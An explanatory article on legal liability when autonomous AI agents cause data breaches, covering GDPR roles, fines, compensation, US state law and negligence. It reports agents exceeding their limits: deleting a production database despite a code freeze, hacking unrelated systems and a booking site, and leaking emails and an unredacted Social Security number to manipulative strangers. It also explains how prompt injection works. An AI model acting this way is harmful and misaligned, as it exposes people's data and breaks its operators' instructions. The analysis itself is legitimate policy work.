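# Who pays when an autonomous AI agent causes a data breach

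## Agents, data breaches and the companies involved

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending email or querying a database, with little human direction. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, disclosed or accessed without authority. When an agent causes a breach, the costs include investigating it, notifying customers, hiring lawyers and losing business. These losses may fall on the people whose data was affected, the organisation that used the agent, the companies that built it, or an insurer. Data-protection law, the law of negligence and product liability, contracts between the companies, and cyber insurance determine how the losses are divided. The division also affects safety, because a company has less reason to prevent an agent's mistakes if it can make its customers pay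 for them.

### How an agent gets its access

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a company adds software that gives the model a list of tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a customer database. When the model's output contains a tool request, the software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model as new input. This loop repeats until the task ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the connecting code "scaffolding".

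"Agentic AI" has no legal definition, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, so researchers go by what a system can do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products. It includes only systems that can make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and can change their environment as well as converse. Six of the 30 can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and run with no human involved during the task.

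Each tool needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the other system accepts as proof of permission. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, usually issues the credential and chooses how much access it gives. An agent that books meetings might get read-only access to one calendar, or access to the whole office account because that was quicker to set up. In *AI agents raise new cybersecurity and liability questions*, Hengesbaugh relays advice that companies should manage an agent like any other privileged user, since an agent that can reach a financial system or an internal database effectively has an identity there. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), only 46% of the organisations in IBM's study secured the keys, service accounts and other machine credentials in their AI workflows.

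### Developer, vendor, deployer and the people whose data it is

At least three companies can be involved in one agent. The developer trains the model, the vendor builds the agent on that model and sells it, and the deployer buys the agent and connects it to its own records, which hold data about customers, employees or patients. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does as both developer and vendor of ChatGPT Agent. Most vendors, though, pay to use another company's model, and Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

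Staufer and colleagues' account of HubSpot's Breeze agents shows how control can be divided among companies. HubSpot sells business software, and Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot's customers create an agent by filling in a template, and they decide whether its actions need a person's approval. Approval is the default, but an agent with an automatic trigger can work in the background without it. The researchers describe the result as a joint product that neither side fully controls, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. The vendor and developer can also be separate companies, as they were when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software firm. The vendor was Cursor and the developer was Anthropic, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*.

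Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that the parties can also include the cloud provider that hosts the model and the user who set the task. A business that builds on a freely downloadable model may have no contractual claim against the model's developer.

The makers of 25 of the 30 agents in the index had published no internal safety results, and platforms on which customers build their own agents generally offered guardrails as optional modules. A deployer therefore often chooses safeguards without seeing the test results that would show which ones it needs. This weighs against the simplest view of responsibility, which is that the enterprise carries some of the liability because it collected the data and people trusted it with them. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 took this view, adding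 that he is not a lawyer. One argument for it is that the deployer is the only company the victims know, since they rarely deal with the vendor or the developer.

Regulators have so far said in general terms that organisations are responsible for their agents, while admitting that dividing this responsibility is hard. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data-protection law, holds that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate", a phrase that covers every company in the chain. It also says that one of the new risks is the difficulty of determining which company is the controller, the one that decides why and how to process the data, and which is a processor acting for it. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents in joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US civilian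 cybersecurity agency, announced in May. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that no single actor can ensure an agent's security.

### Three ways an agent can cause a breach

Blame depends heavily on whether there was an attacker, whether anyone entered a system without permission, and whether the party that suffered the loss had a contract with the party that caused it.

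**Misuse of granted access** occurs when an agent misuses permissions that the deployer gave it on purpose. It attaches the wrong file, writes to the wrong address or deletes records it should have kept. There is no attacker, and the agent was entitled to open the records. Only the disclosure or deletion was unauthorized. Breaches without an attacker are common even where no AI is involved. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) gives IBM's split as 55% malicious attacks, 23% human error and 22% IT failure. With no criminal to blame, the dispute is between companies that have contracts with one another. The deployer can argue that the product was faulty, and the vendor can answer that the deployer gave the agent too much access or too little supervision.

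**Manipulation by an outsider.** The attacker need not steal a password, because the agent already has one. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. This works because a model receives the deployer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text. To defend against this, companies can train models to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious wording. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects that all these defences impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. The note proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with real powers that an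 outsider can trick it into using.

If that is right, the weakness supports opposite arguments about fault. A vendor can argue that no supplier could have removed it, so a prudent deployer would have kept the agent away from sensitive records. A deployer can reply that the vendor knew it could not fix the flaw and still sold the product for use with such records. The attacker is also to blame, but is often impossible to find or to collect from.

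In some breaches, an agent leaves the environment in which its operator meant it to work and gets into the computers of an unrelated organisation. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models did this to other companies in 2026. Even a trivial request can lead to such a breach. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. Such access is unauthorised in the ordinary sense, yet it may be that no person intended it. The victim also has no contract with the agent's user, vendor or developer, so it never had a chance to bargain over who would pay and must rely on the general law.

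The types of breach are not always distinct in practice. An agent that searches for a credential nobody meant it to have, and finds one in a file, falls somewhere between misuse of granted access and intrusion. Manipulation can also be so slight that it hardly looks like an attack, and a laboratory study published in February 2026 recorded two disclosures that resulted from such manipulation.

### The disclosures in *Agents of Chaos*

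In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running a personal assistant. Each agent had an isolated virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and a place on a chat server, and the researchers did not restrict its use of tools. Some agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, and the paper reports eleven cases.

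In one case, a researcher with no authority over an agent complained to it about lost emails, said time was running out, and asked for a list of every message since the previous day. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, it sent the contents of nine unrelated emails.

In another, the team planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of a fictional owner. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but it provided the whole email when asked, with the number unredacted.

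In both disclosures, an outsider asked for the information and gave a plausible story, using no hidden instructions or technical skill. Both count as manipulation in the broad sense, though a vendor's lawyer might call them a failure to set access controls. The study does not establish how often such incidents happen. The researchers wanted to show that the vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example, and they gave early-stage software far more freedom than a careful company would. Some attacks also failed. For example, an agent that had leaked emails would not alter the stored copies, despite repeated attempts to persuade it.

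Shapira and colleagues discuss blame most fully in a different case, in which an agent wiped its owner's email set-up at a stranger's request. They say the blame could fall on the stranger, the owner for not configuring access controls, the framework's developers for allowing unrestricted commands, or the model provider for training that left the agent open to pressure, but they do not choose among them.

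### What a breach costs

The usual source for the cost of a data breach is an annual IBM-sponsored study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports a global average of $4.99 million across 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Interviewers ask people inside each organisation to estimate what it spent and lost. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) describes the method, which divides the cost into four categories.

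| Heading | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| Detection and escalation | Forensic investigation, audits, crisis management, briefing the board |
| Notification | Letters and calls to the people affected, working out legal duties, dealing with regulators |
| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, new accounts or cards, discounts, legal fees, regulatory fines |
| Lost business | Downtime, departing customers, the cost of winning new ones, damage to reputation |

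Fines make up less of this cost than many people expect. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), detection, escalation and lost business made up about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million. The remaining $1.8 million or so covered notification, legal fees, fines and the rest of the response, although response costs grew fastest.

Most of the average is therefore first-party loss, meaning the organisation's own costs. Third-party loss is what the organisation owes to others, chiefly damages and settlements. IBM includes legal expenditure but does not list compensation separately, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of a breach that ends in a large class action. It also excludes the time and money that people in the database lose, including through fraud, unless they recover those losses from the organisation.

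IBM warns that its sample is not a statistical one, probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and contains no very small or very large breaches. The breaches in the 2025 edition involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records. Costs also vary greatly by country, and the US average for 2026 was $11.5 million.

There is less evidence on agents in particular. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of incidents involving prompt injection at $5.89 million and found that 92% of the organisations that reported an attack on their AI systems lacked proper access controls for them. Those figures concern attacks. If an agent sent a file to the wrong person with no attacker involved, the incident would presumably fall under human error or IT failure, where nobody could tell it apart from incidents that didn't involve an agent.

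### The travel company

The mechanisms that divide a loss are easier to compare using a single example. Suppose a travel company buys a customer-support agent from a vendor, and the agent runs on a model trained by a separate developer. The company lets the agent read customer records and send email, as the job requires. The agent then emails the passport details of 100,000 customers to the wrong recipient. No outsider has manipulated the agent, and nobody has broken into any system.

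The total cost is $5 million, including the company's own expenses and what it owes to others. This round figure is based on IBM's global average and is not a forecast for a breach of this size, which would be near the top of the range IBM studies. The customers have a contract only with the travel company. The travel company has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer.

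## Data-protection law: who must report, who is fined and who compensates

Suppose that 10,000 of the travel company's 100,000 customers live in California and the rest in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The leaked passport details are personal data in all of these places, but the legal duties differ. In the EU, the duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, with the same article numbers. Neither text mentions AI agents. Both assign duties to companies according to their role in handling the data.

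### Controller and processor

Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, alone or with others. The travel company is the controller because it connected the agent to its records to answer customers' questions. The vendor is a processor if it runs the agent on its own servers. The developer is usually a processor too, working under the vendor, because the agent sends text from customer records to the developer's model. Under Article 28(4), the vendor is liable to the travel company for the developer's failures as well as its own.

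The companies cannot settle these roles by naming them in a document. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in case C-683/21 shows why. In spring 2020 Lithuania's National Public Health Centre chose a company, ITSS, to build a mobile app for tracking people exposed to COVID-19. The two never signed a contract, and the Centre never acquired the app, but 3,802 people used it and entered their ID numbers, locations and addresses. The Lithuanian regulator fined the Centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000. The Centre argued that ITSS was the sole controller, and ITSS argued that it was only a processor.

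The Court asked who had actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing for their own ends. The Centre had commissioned the app to do its own job and helped decide what the app would ask, so in principle it was a controller, even though it had never handled the data itself. The privacy policy named it as a controller, but that counted only if the Centre had agreed to it. The Centre could avoid responsibility for the app's public release only by showing that it had expressly objected beforehand.

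Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads this as the Court's first decision on legal responsibility for AI tools, while noting that the judgment never uses the term "artificial intelligence". That reading goes a little far, because the app only asked people questions and stored the answers, as the parties had designed it to do. The ruling is therefore strong authority on who is responsible for a tool that works as planned, but weaker authority when a tool does not.

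A vendor can also be a joint controller. The Court of Justice of the EU held that companies can be joint controllers without an agreement between them, if their separate decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect on why and how the data are processed. A vendor whose default settings determine which records an agent opens, and whether a person must approve its emails, arguably makes such decisions. The counter-argument is that a processor may offer a standard product, and that the customer decides on the means by accepting it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes roughly this view in its general guidelines on controllers and processors. Joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility, because a regulator or court looks at how far each was involved, and at what stage.

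### The duty to keep the data secure

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. It does not require them to prevent every breach, so much of the argument in a dispute over an agent will be about what the deployer did before the breach.

The ICO's report on agentic AI gives examples of poor implementation, including agents with no clear purpose, agents connected to databases that their tasks do not require, and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists measures the regulator suggests considering, such as letting users choose which databases an agent can reach, masking personal data, and requiring human approval before the agent opens it.

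The travel company would do badly on this test. An agent that answers one customer at a time needs only that customer's booking, and rarely a passport number. Whoever gave this agent access to the whole table made the large breach possible. If the company had limited each query to the customer in the conversation, the agent could still have sent the wrong person's details by mistake, but not those of 100,000 people.

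It is harder to say whether the vendor also broke Article 32, which requires a processor to secure its own processing. A vendor with unpatched servers plainly breaks it. But if the servers were secure and the model sent the files to the wrong address, the travel company could argue that software that sends passport files to strangers is not secure in any useful sense. The vendor could reply that it processed the data exactly as the customer's settings allowed. No ruling from the Court of Justice settles this.

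### Who reports the breach, and how fast

An agent causes a personal data breach whether it accidentally deletes customer records or emails them to a stranger.

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor has to notify only the controller, also without undue delay. Under the Board's guidelines, the controller's 72 hours begin when the processor tells it about the breach, so a processor's delay does not by itself make the controller miss the deadline. It is less clear when a company becomes "aware" of a mistake that, for a week, appears only in a log that the agent wrote and no employee read.

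Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the affected people if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, unless an exception applies, such as the data having been encrypted. The Board's 2021 examples include a case very similar to the travel company's. A public employment office emailed jobseekers about training courses and mistakenly attached a file with the names, addresses and social security numbers of more than 60,000 of them. The Board said the office had to notify both the regulator and the jobseekers. A misdirected file is less dangerous if the sender knows the recipient and trusts them to delete it, but with 100,000 sets of passport details involved, the travel company could hardly avoid notifying its customers.

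The deployer is responsible for all of this. Secure Agentics, a practitioner's newsletter, tells companies that use agents that a breach is "reportable by you" if a prompt injection leads a support agent to send a customer's medical history to a stranger.

The EU may soon relax these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. Controllers would have to notify the regulator only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk", and would have 96 hours instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It accepted both changes but wants one reporting point per country instead of the single EU-wide one the Commission proposed (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,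 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and talks between the institutions can start only after that. For now, no one's obligations have changed (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026).

The change would particularly affect the reporting of breaches by agents, because many of their mistakes are small. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, for example, an agent gave a stranger nine unrelated emails. A company would probably have to report such a disclosure today, but often would not under the proposal. Regulators would then lose one of the few ways they could learn how often agents leak data.

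### Fines

Article 83 sets two maximum fines, each a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for breaking the security or notification duties in Articles 32 to 34, and €20 million or 4% for breaking the basic principles in Article 5, which include keeping data confidential. For a travel company with a turnover of €200 million, the fixed sums apply because 2% and 4% of its turnover are only €4 million and €8 million. If the company belongs to a group with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximums rise to €100 million and €200 million. SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR* (2023) explains that the calculation uses the whole group's turnover, as the Court decided in C-807/21, *Deutsche Wohnen*.

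These are maximums, and actual fines are usually much lower. Regulators must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, what security measures were in place and what the company did to limit the harm, among other factors.

Both rulings also held that a regulator may fine a controller only if the controller broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and that member states may not legislate for fines without fault. This requirement probably won't help companies much when their agents do things nobody expected. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a controller can be at fault without realising that it is breaking the GDPR, as long as it "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct". The travel company may have had no way to foresee that particular email, but the relevant conduct is giving an agent open access to passport records and leaving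 it to work alone. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and others have warned publicly that agents are easy to mislead, and a company that ignored those warnings would struggle to show that it could not have known the risk.

The regulator also does not have to find a guilty employee. As PwC notes in its summary of the two cases, a company can be at fault even if its management neither took part nor knew. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court also rejected a German rule that allowed a fine on a company only where the authorities could attribute the infringement to an identified person. Under that rule, a breach in which an agent acted alone and every employee followed procedure might have been very hard to punish.

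Because a fine requires fault, a company that tested the agent, limited its access and had someone monitor it could suffer a breach and still owe no fine.

### When the agent goes beyond its instructions

Under the Lithuanian ruling, a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf. But the Court held that a controller is not responsible for processing that the processor carried out for its own purposes, in a way incompatible with the framework the controller had set, or in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented to. Article 28(10) then treats the processor as the controller of that processing.

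These limits seem at first to help deployers. If the travel company told the agent to email each customer's records only to that customer, and the agent sent them elsewhere, the processing went against the company's instructions and the vendor should be liable.

The argument fails if no processor is involved. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in its account of the ICO's view that an agent is software and has no legal personality, so it cannot be a processor or become a controller. A human employee who copies the customer database to sell it can become a controller and be personally responsible for the theft. An agent cannot take over responsibility in that way, so some company is always responsible. If the travel company installed the agent and runs it on its own systems, that can only be the travel company.

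Where the vendor does run the agent, the deployer has a real case. Its strongest facts might resemble those of the Replit incident of July 2025, which the newsletter Secure Agentics recounts. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives even though its user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. A freeze is about as clear an instruction as a customer can give, and deleting the database was incompatible with it. The newsletter is therefore too confident in claiming that, had Lemkin been a UK financial firm with personal data in the database, the ICO would have pursued the firm as controller and not Replit.

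The vendor can reply that Article 28(10) applies to a processor that breaks the GDPR "by determining the purposes and means of processing", whereas Replit's product malfunctioned without Replit deciding to delete anything. The Court's formula is wider than the article's, since it also covers processing that is merely incompatible with the controller's arrangements, but the Court was not considering an accident. The vendor can also argue that the controller chose a tool known to depart from instructions sometimes, and so accepted that risk.

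The outcome of many of these disputes will probably depend on how specific the instructions were. A company that gives an agent a mailbox and tells it to "handle customer enquiries" has set a framework so loose that almost any email fits within it, which weakens the company's own defence. The ICO also lists overly broad purposes among the risks of agentic AI, though for other reasons.

Even if the vendor became the controller of the stray email, the travel company would still have its own duty under Article 32 and could still be fined for giving the agent too much access. The Court of Justice took a similarly strict view of compensation in 2024, in C-741/21, *juris*. A legal publisher had kept sending a lawyer advertising after he objected, and blamed an employee who had not followed instructions. The Court held that a controller cannot escape liability just by pointing to the failure of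 a person acting under its authority. The same reasoning would probably apply to a controller that blames an AI agent.

### Two British fines that reached the supplier

In March 2025 the ICO issued its first fine against a processor under the UK GDPR. It fined Advanced, a software company that handled data for the National Health Service and care providers. In August 2022 attackers had broken in through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password). They took data on 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care at home.

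In October 2025 the ICO fined two companies in the Capita group, an outsourcing business, after hackers stole data on 6.6 million people in 2023. An alarm went off within ten minutes of an employee downloading a malicious file, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the device. The ICO fined the parent company as a controller and its subsidiary Capita Pension Solutions, which administers hundreds of pension schemes, as a processor.

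| Company | Role | Fine | Amount first proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced | Processor | £3.07 million | £6.09 million |
| Capita plc | Controller | £8 million | £45 million for the two Capita companies together |
| Capita Pension Solutions | Processor | £6 million | (included above) |

Both groups settled with the ICO and agreed not to appeal. The fines come to about £39 per affected person for Advanced and £2 for Capita, so the number of victims is a poor guide to the size of a fine. The ICO did not fine the health bodies or pension schemes that had entrusted the data to these suppliers.

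The Advanced and Capita cases give a deployer only partial reason to expect the ICO to go after its vendor. Attackers got into those companies' own systems through gaps that the companies could have closed, so the precedents fit well if an agent's vendor leaves its servers open. In the travel company's case, the fault may lie in permissions that the deployer itself granted. The deployer would then be the company whose security failed, and the same reasoning would make it responsible.

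### Compensation

Fines go to the state. People whose data leaked must claim compensation under Article 82, and they must show an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between the two. Damage includes distress and other non-financial harm, with no minimum level of seriousness.

The most important ruling for breaches is C-340/21, from December 2023. Hackers had attacked Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people, and one of them sued for about €510 because she feared that criminals would misuse her details. The Court of Justice decided several points that carry over to agents:

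- A leak does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. The national court must examine the measures.
- The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The claimant does not have to prove the opposite.
- An attack by outsiders does not automatically excuse the controller, which must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.
- Fear of misuse can count as damage, provided that the national court finds the fear well founded.

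The burden of proof may be the hardest of these for deployers. To meet it, the travel company would need records of what the agent could access, how it was tested and why the company thought its safeguards sufficient. The vendor and the developer hold some of that evidence, and most makers of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed had published no internal safety results. Under the ruling on outsiders, a deployer cannot simply blame whoever planted the hostile instructions in a prompt injection, because the claimant will ask why an agent that reads strangers' emails could also open the customer database.

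An agent's mistake that involves no attacker is closer to C-687/21, *MediaMarktSaturn*, decided a month later. Staff at an electronics shop had mistakenly given one customer's paperwork, including his income and bank details, to another customer, and recovered it within about half an hour. The Court held that such an error does not in itself prove inadequate security, and that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation if no third party read the data. If the recipient of the travel company's email could show that they deleted it unopened, most of the claims could fail.

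In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation for the mere loss of control over data that outsiders had scraped from Facebook. Passport details are more sensitive, but at €100 each, 20,000 customers who sued and won would receive €2 million in total.

Under Article 82(4), where several controllers or processors are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the victim for the whole amount. A customer can therefore sue the travel company alone, without working out which company made which mistake. Article 82(5) then lets the company that paid recover from the others according to their share of the responsibility. If compensation came to €2 million and a court put 60% of the blame on the travel company and 40% on the vendor, the travel company would pay the full €2 million and could claim €800,000 back.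 If the vendor were insolvent by then, the travel company would bear the loss, not the customers.

This right of recovery has two limits. First, under Article 82(2) a processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. The vendor in the example may have done neither. Second, the right covers only compensation paid to victims, not the travel company's own costs from investigating, writing to customers and losing business, which make up most of the loss in an average breach. To recover those costs, the company must rely on its contract with the vendor, which may also limit how much it can recover.

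### What regulators have said about agents

The ICO has been the most explicit, stating in its January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations are responsible for their agents. In October, Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, added that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

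The ICO's January report is not binding. Inside Privacy notes that the ICO expressly presents it as neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations. In the report, the ICO doubted that leaving governance to end users would always work, so suppliers may have to build in robust controls before selling an agent. That would shift part of the burden from deployers to vendors, but the ICO has so far made no rule requiring it.

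The ICO asked for evidence on agents until 20 November 2026. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists agent security, logging and who counts as controller among the themes. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, so rules on agents may follow. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on agents in online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

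The European Data Protection Board has said less about agents. Its main opinion on AI, from December 2024, concerns the personal data used to train models and whether a model trained unlawfully can be used lawfully. The Board also commissioned a report on the privacy risks of language models from an outside expert, Isabel Barberá. That report discusses agents but does not bind the Board. Companies in the EU must apply the general guidelines on controllers, processors and breaches by analogy.

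There seems to be no published fine in the EU or the UK over a breach that an agent caused. The nearest thing is an inquiry by the ICO, which has contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). This at least shows that the regulator is questioning the companies that make the models, not only those that use them.

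### The United States

America has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but every state has its own breach-notification law. Typically, a business that owns or licenses the data must tell the people affected, while one that only maintains the data must tell the owner. Much as in Europe, then, the travel company writes to its customers and the vendor writes to the travel company. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. A business that notifies more than 500 residents must also inform the state's attorney general.

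US state laws define a breach more narrowly than the GDPR does. California's statute covers the unauthorized acquisition of computerized data, while some other states, including New York, also count unauthorized access. If an agent wipes a customer database but nobody obtains the records, the company may therefore not have to notify anyone, although the deletion would be a personal data breach under the GDPR.

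The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has long treated poor data security as unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld that approach in a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it typically obtains an order requiring the company to maintain a security programme for up to 20 years, and it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order.

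The FTC can pursue a vendor directly because its authority does not depend on whether a company is a controller or a processor. It pursued Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software to charities and schools, after a hacker stole the data of its customers' donors in 2020. The FTC's 2024 order imposed no fine, but Blackbaud had already agreed to pay $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia. An agent vendor would also risk a deception case if it advertised, without evidence, that its product was safe for confidential records.

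Section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code is the strongest American provision for individuals. It lets consumers claim a fixed sum without proving any loss, or their actual damages if those are higher. The sum was originally $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, but California adjusts it for inflation in January of every odd-numbered year, and it has been $107 to $799 since January 2025.

For the travel company's 10,000 Californians, that gives:

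- at the minimum, 10,000 × $107 = $1.07 million
- at the maximum, 10,000 × $799 = $7.99 million

The upper figure, which is for only a tenth of the customers, exceeds the $5 million assumed as the total cost of the breach. A court chooses a figure within the range based on factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted and the defendant's assets.

The customers could claim only if the data was unencrypted and of a kind the law lists, such as a name together with a passport number, and the breach resulted from the business's failure to maintain reasonable security. They must also give the business 30 days' notice, and they lose the fixed sums if it cures the violation in that time. Improving security afterwards does not count as a cure, and a sent email cannot be taken back.

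Whether the section covers an agent's misuse of access it was given depends on disputed wording. The section applies to "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure", which a defendant can read as requiring a break-in. On that reading, the section would not apply if an agent used its own permissions to email a file. Some federal judges in California have read the words more broadly, which would cover misuse of granted access. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), one allowed a claim to proceed against a bank that had allegedly shared customer data through tracking tools on its website, with no hacker involved.

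The defendant must be a "business", which California defines much as the GDPR defines a controller, but with minimum thresholds for size or data trading. Again, that is normally the deployer. In 2021, however, a federal judge in South Carolina accepted that a vendor, Blackbaud, might also be a business and refused to dismiss a claim against it under this section. Separate rules govern negligence claims and who has suffered enough harm to sue in federal court.

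### Who pays first, and when the developer owes nothing

In both the United States and Europe, the deployer pays first. The travel company has to investigate immediately so that it can tell the regulator what happened, and it pays for the letters to customers. It is also the obvious company for those customers to sue, and in Europe it may have to compensate them in full before it recovers anything from the vendor. A regulator may fine the vendor instead, as the ICO did with Advanced, but the deployer will have spent its money long before then. The ICO fined Advanced more than two and a half years after the attack.

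The developer's legal position depends mostly on whether it receives the data. If it hosts the model and receives customer records through an online connection, it is normally a processor and must keep the records secure. If it also uses them for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that use. It is also a controller when it runs an agent itself and the agent collects personal data from someone else's computers.

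If the developer publishes the model for download, or sells it to a customer who runs it on private servers, it processes none of the travel company's data. It is then neither controller nor processor for the breach, and Articles 32, 33 and 82 do not apply to it, even if a flaw in the model caused the breach. The GDPR addresses product makers only in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, under which producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. A deployer or victim who wants money from such a developer needs another legal basis for the claim.

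## Negligence and product liability: when a court makes someone pay

Where the GDPR gives no claim, as with the travel company's own costs, a claimant must rely on a contract or on tort law. Tort law lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them, even without a contract. In negligence, the main tort, the claimant must prove that the defendant was careless, but in product liability the claimant must in principle prove only that a product was defective and caused harm.

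To win a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm of a kind that courts compensate.

### Who owes a duty of care

American courts disagree about whether an organisation owes any duty to the people in its database. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen the records of 62,000 employees of a hospital group and used them to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the group, which had required its staff to hand over the data, owed them reasonable care in storing it. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), a state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the Social Security numbers of 4,757 people to about 1,000 recipients. Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty in state law to safeguard personal information, so the claim failed. The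 travel company's breach looks much more like the Georgia case, except that an agent sent the email.

Under California's Civil Code, people who carelessly injure someone else are liable for it, whether the carelessness lies in how they behave or in how they look after what they own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, treats this rule as an existing financial incentive for companies to design, test and deploy AI carefully.

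English courts have decided few cases about harm from AI, so lawyers look to a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is a panel of judges, barristers and academics chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a leading English judge. The statement does not bind courts, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be highly influential. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the taskforce concluded overall that contract, negligence and product liability can already deal with harm from AI without a special regime.

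A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the taskforce's view of each company in the chain. A radiologist owes patients a duty of care whether or not software helps read the scan, and by the same logic a deployer keeps whatever duties it had before it handed the work to an agent. The maker of a specialised application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for users to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee or that were insufficiently tested. The developer in the travel company's case would have trouble relying on this, because answering customers' emails is one of the best-known uses of agents.

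The taskforce also thinks a vendor may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to fix dangers in its product. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage vendors from issuing updates, but expects the legal risk of leaving a known fault unfixed to outweigh that disincentive.

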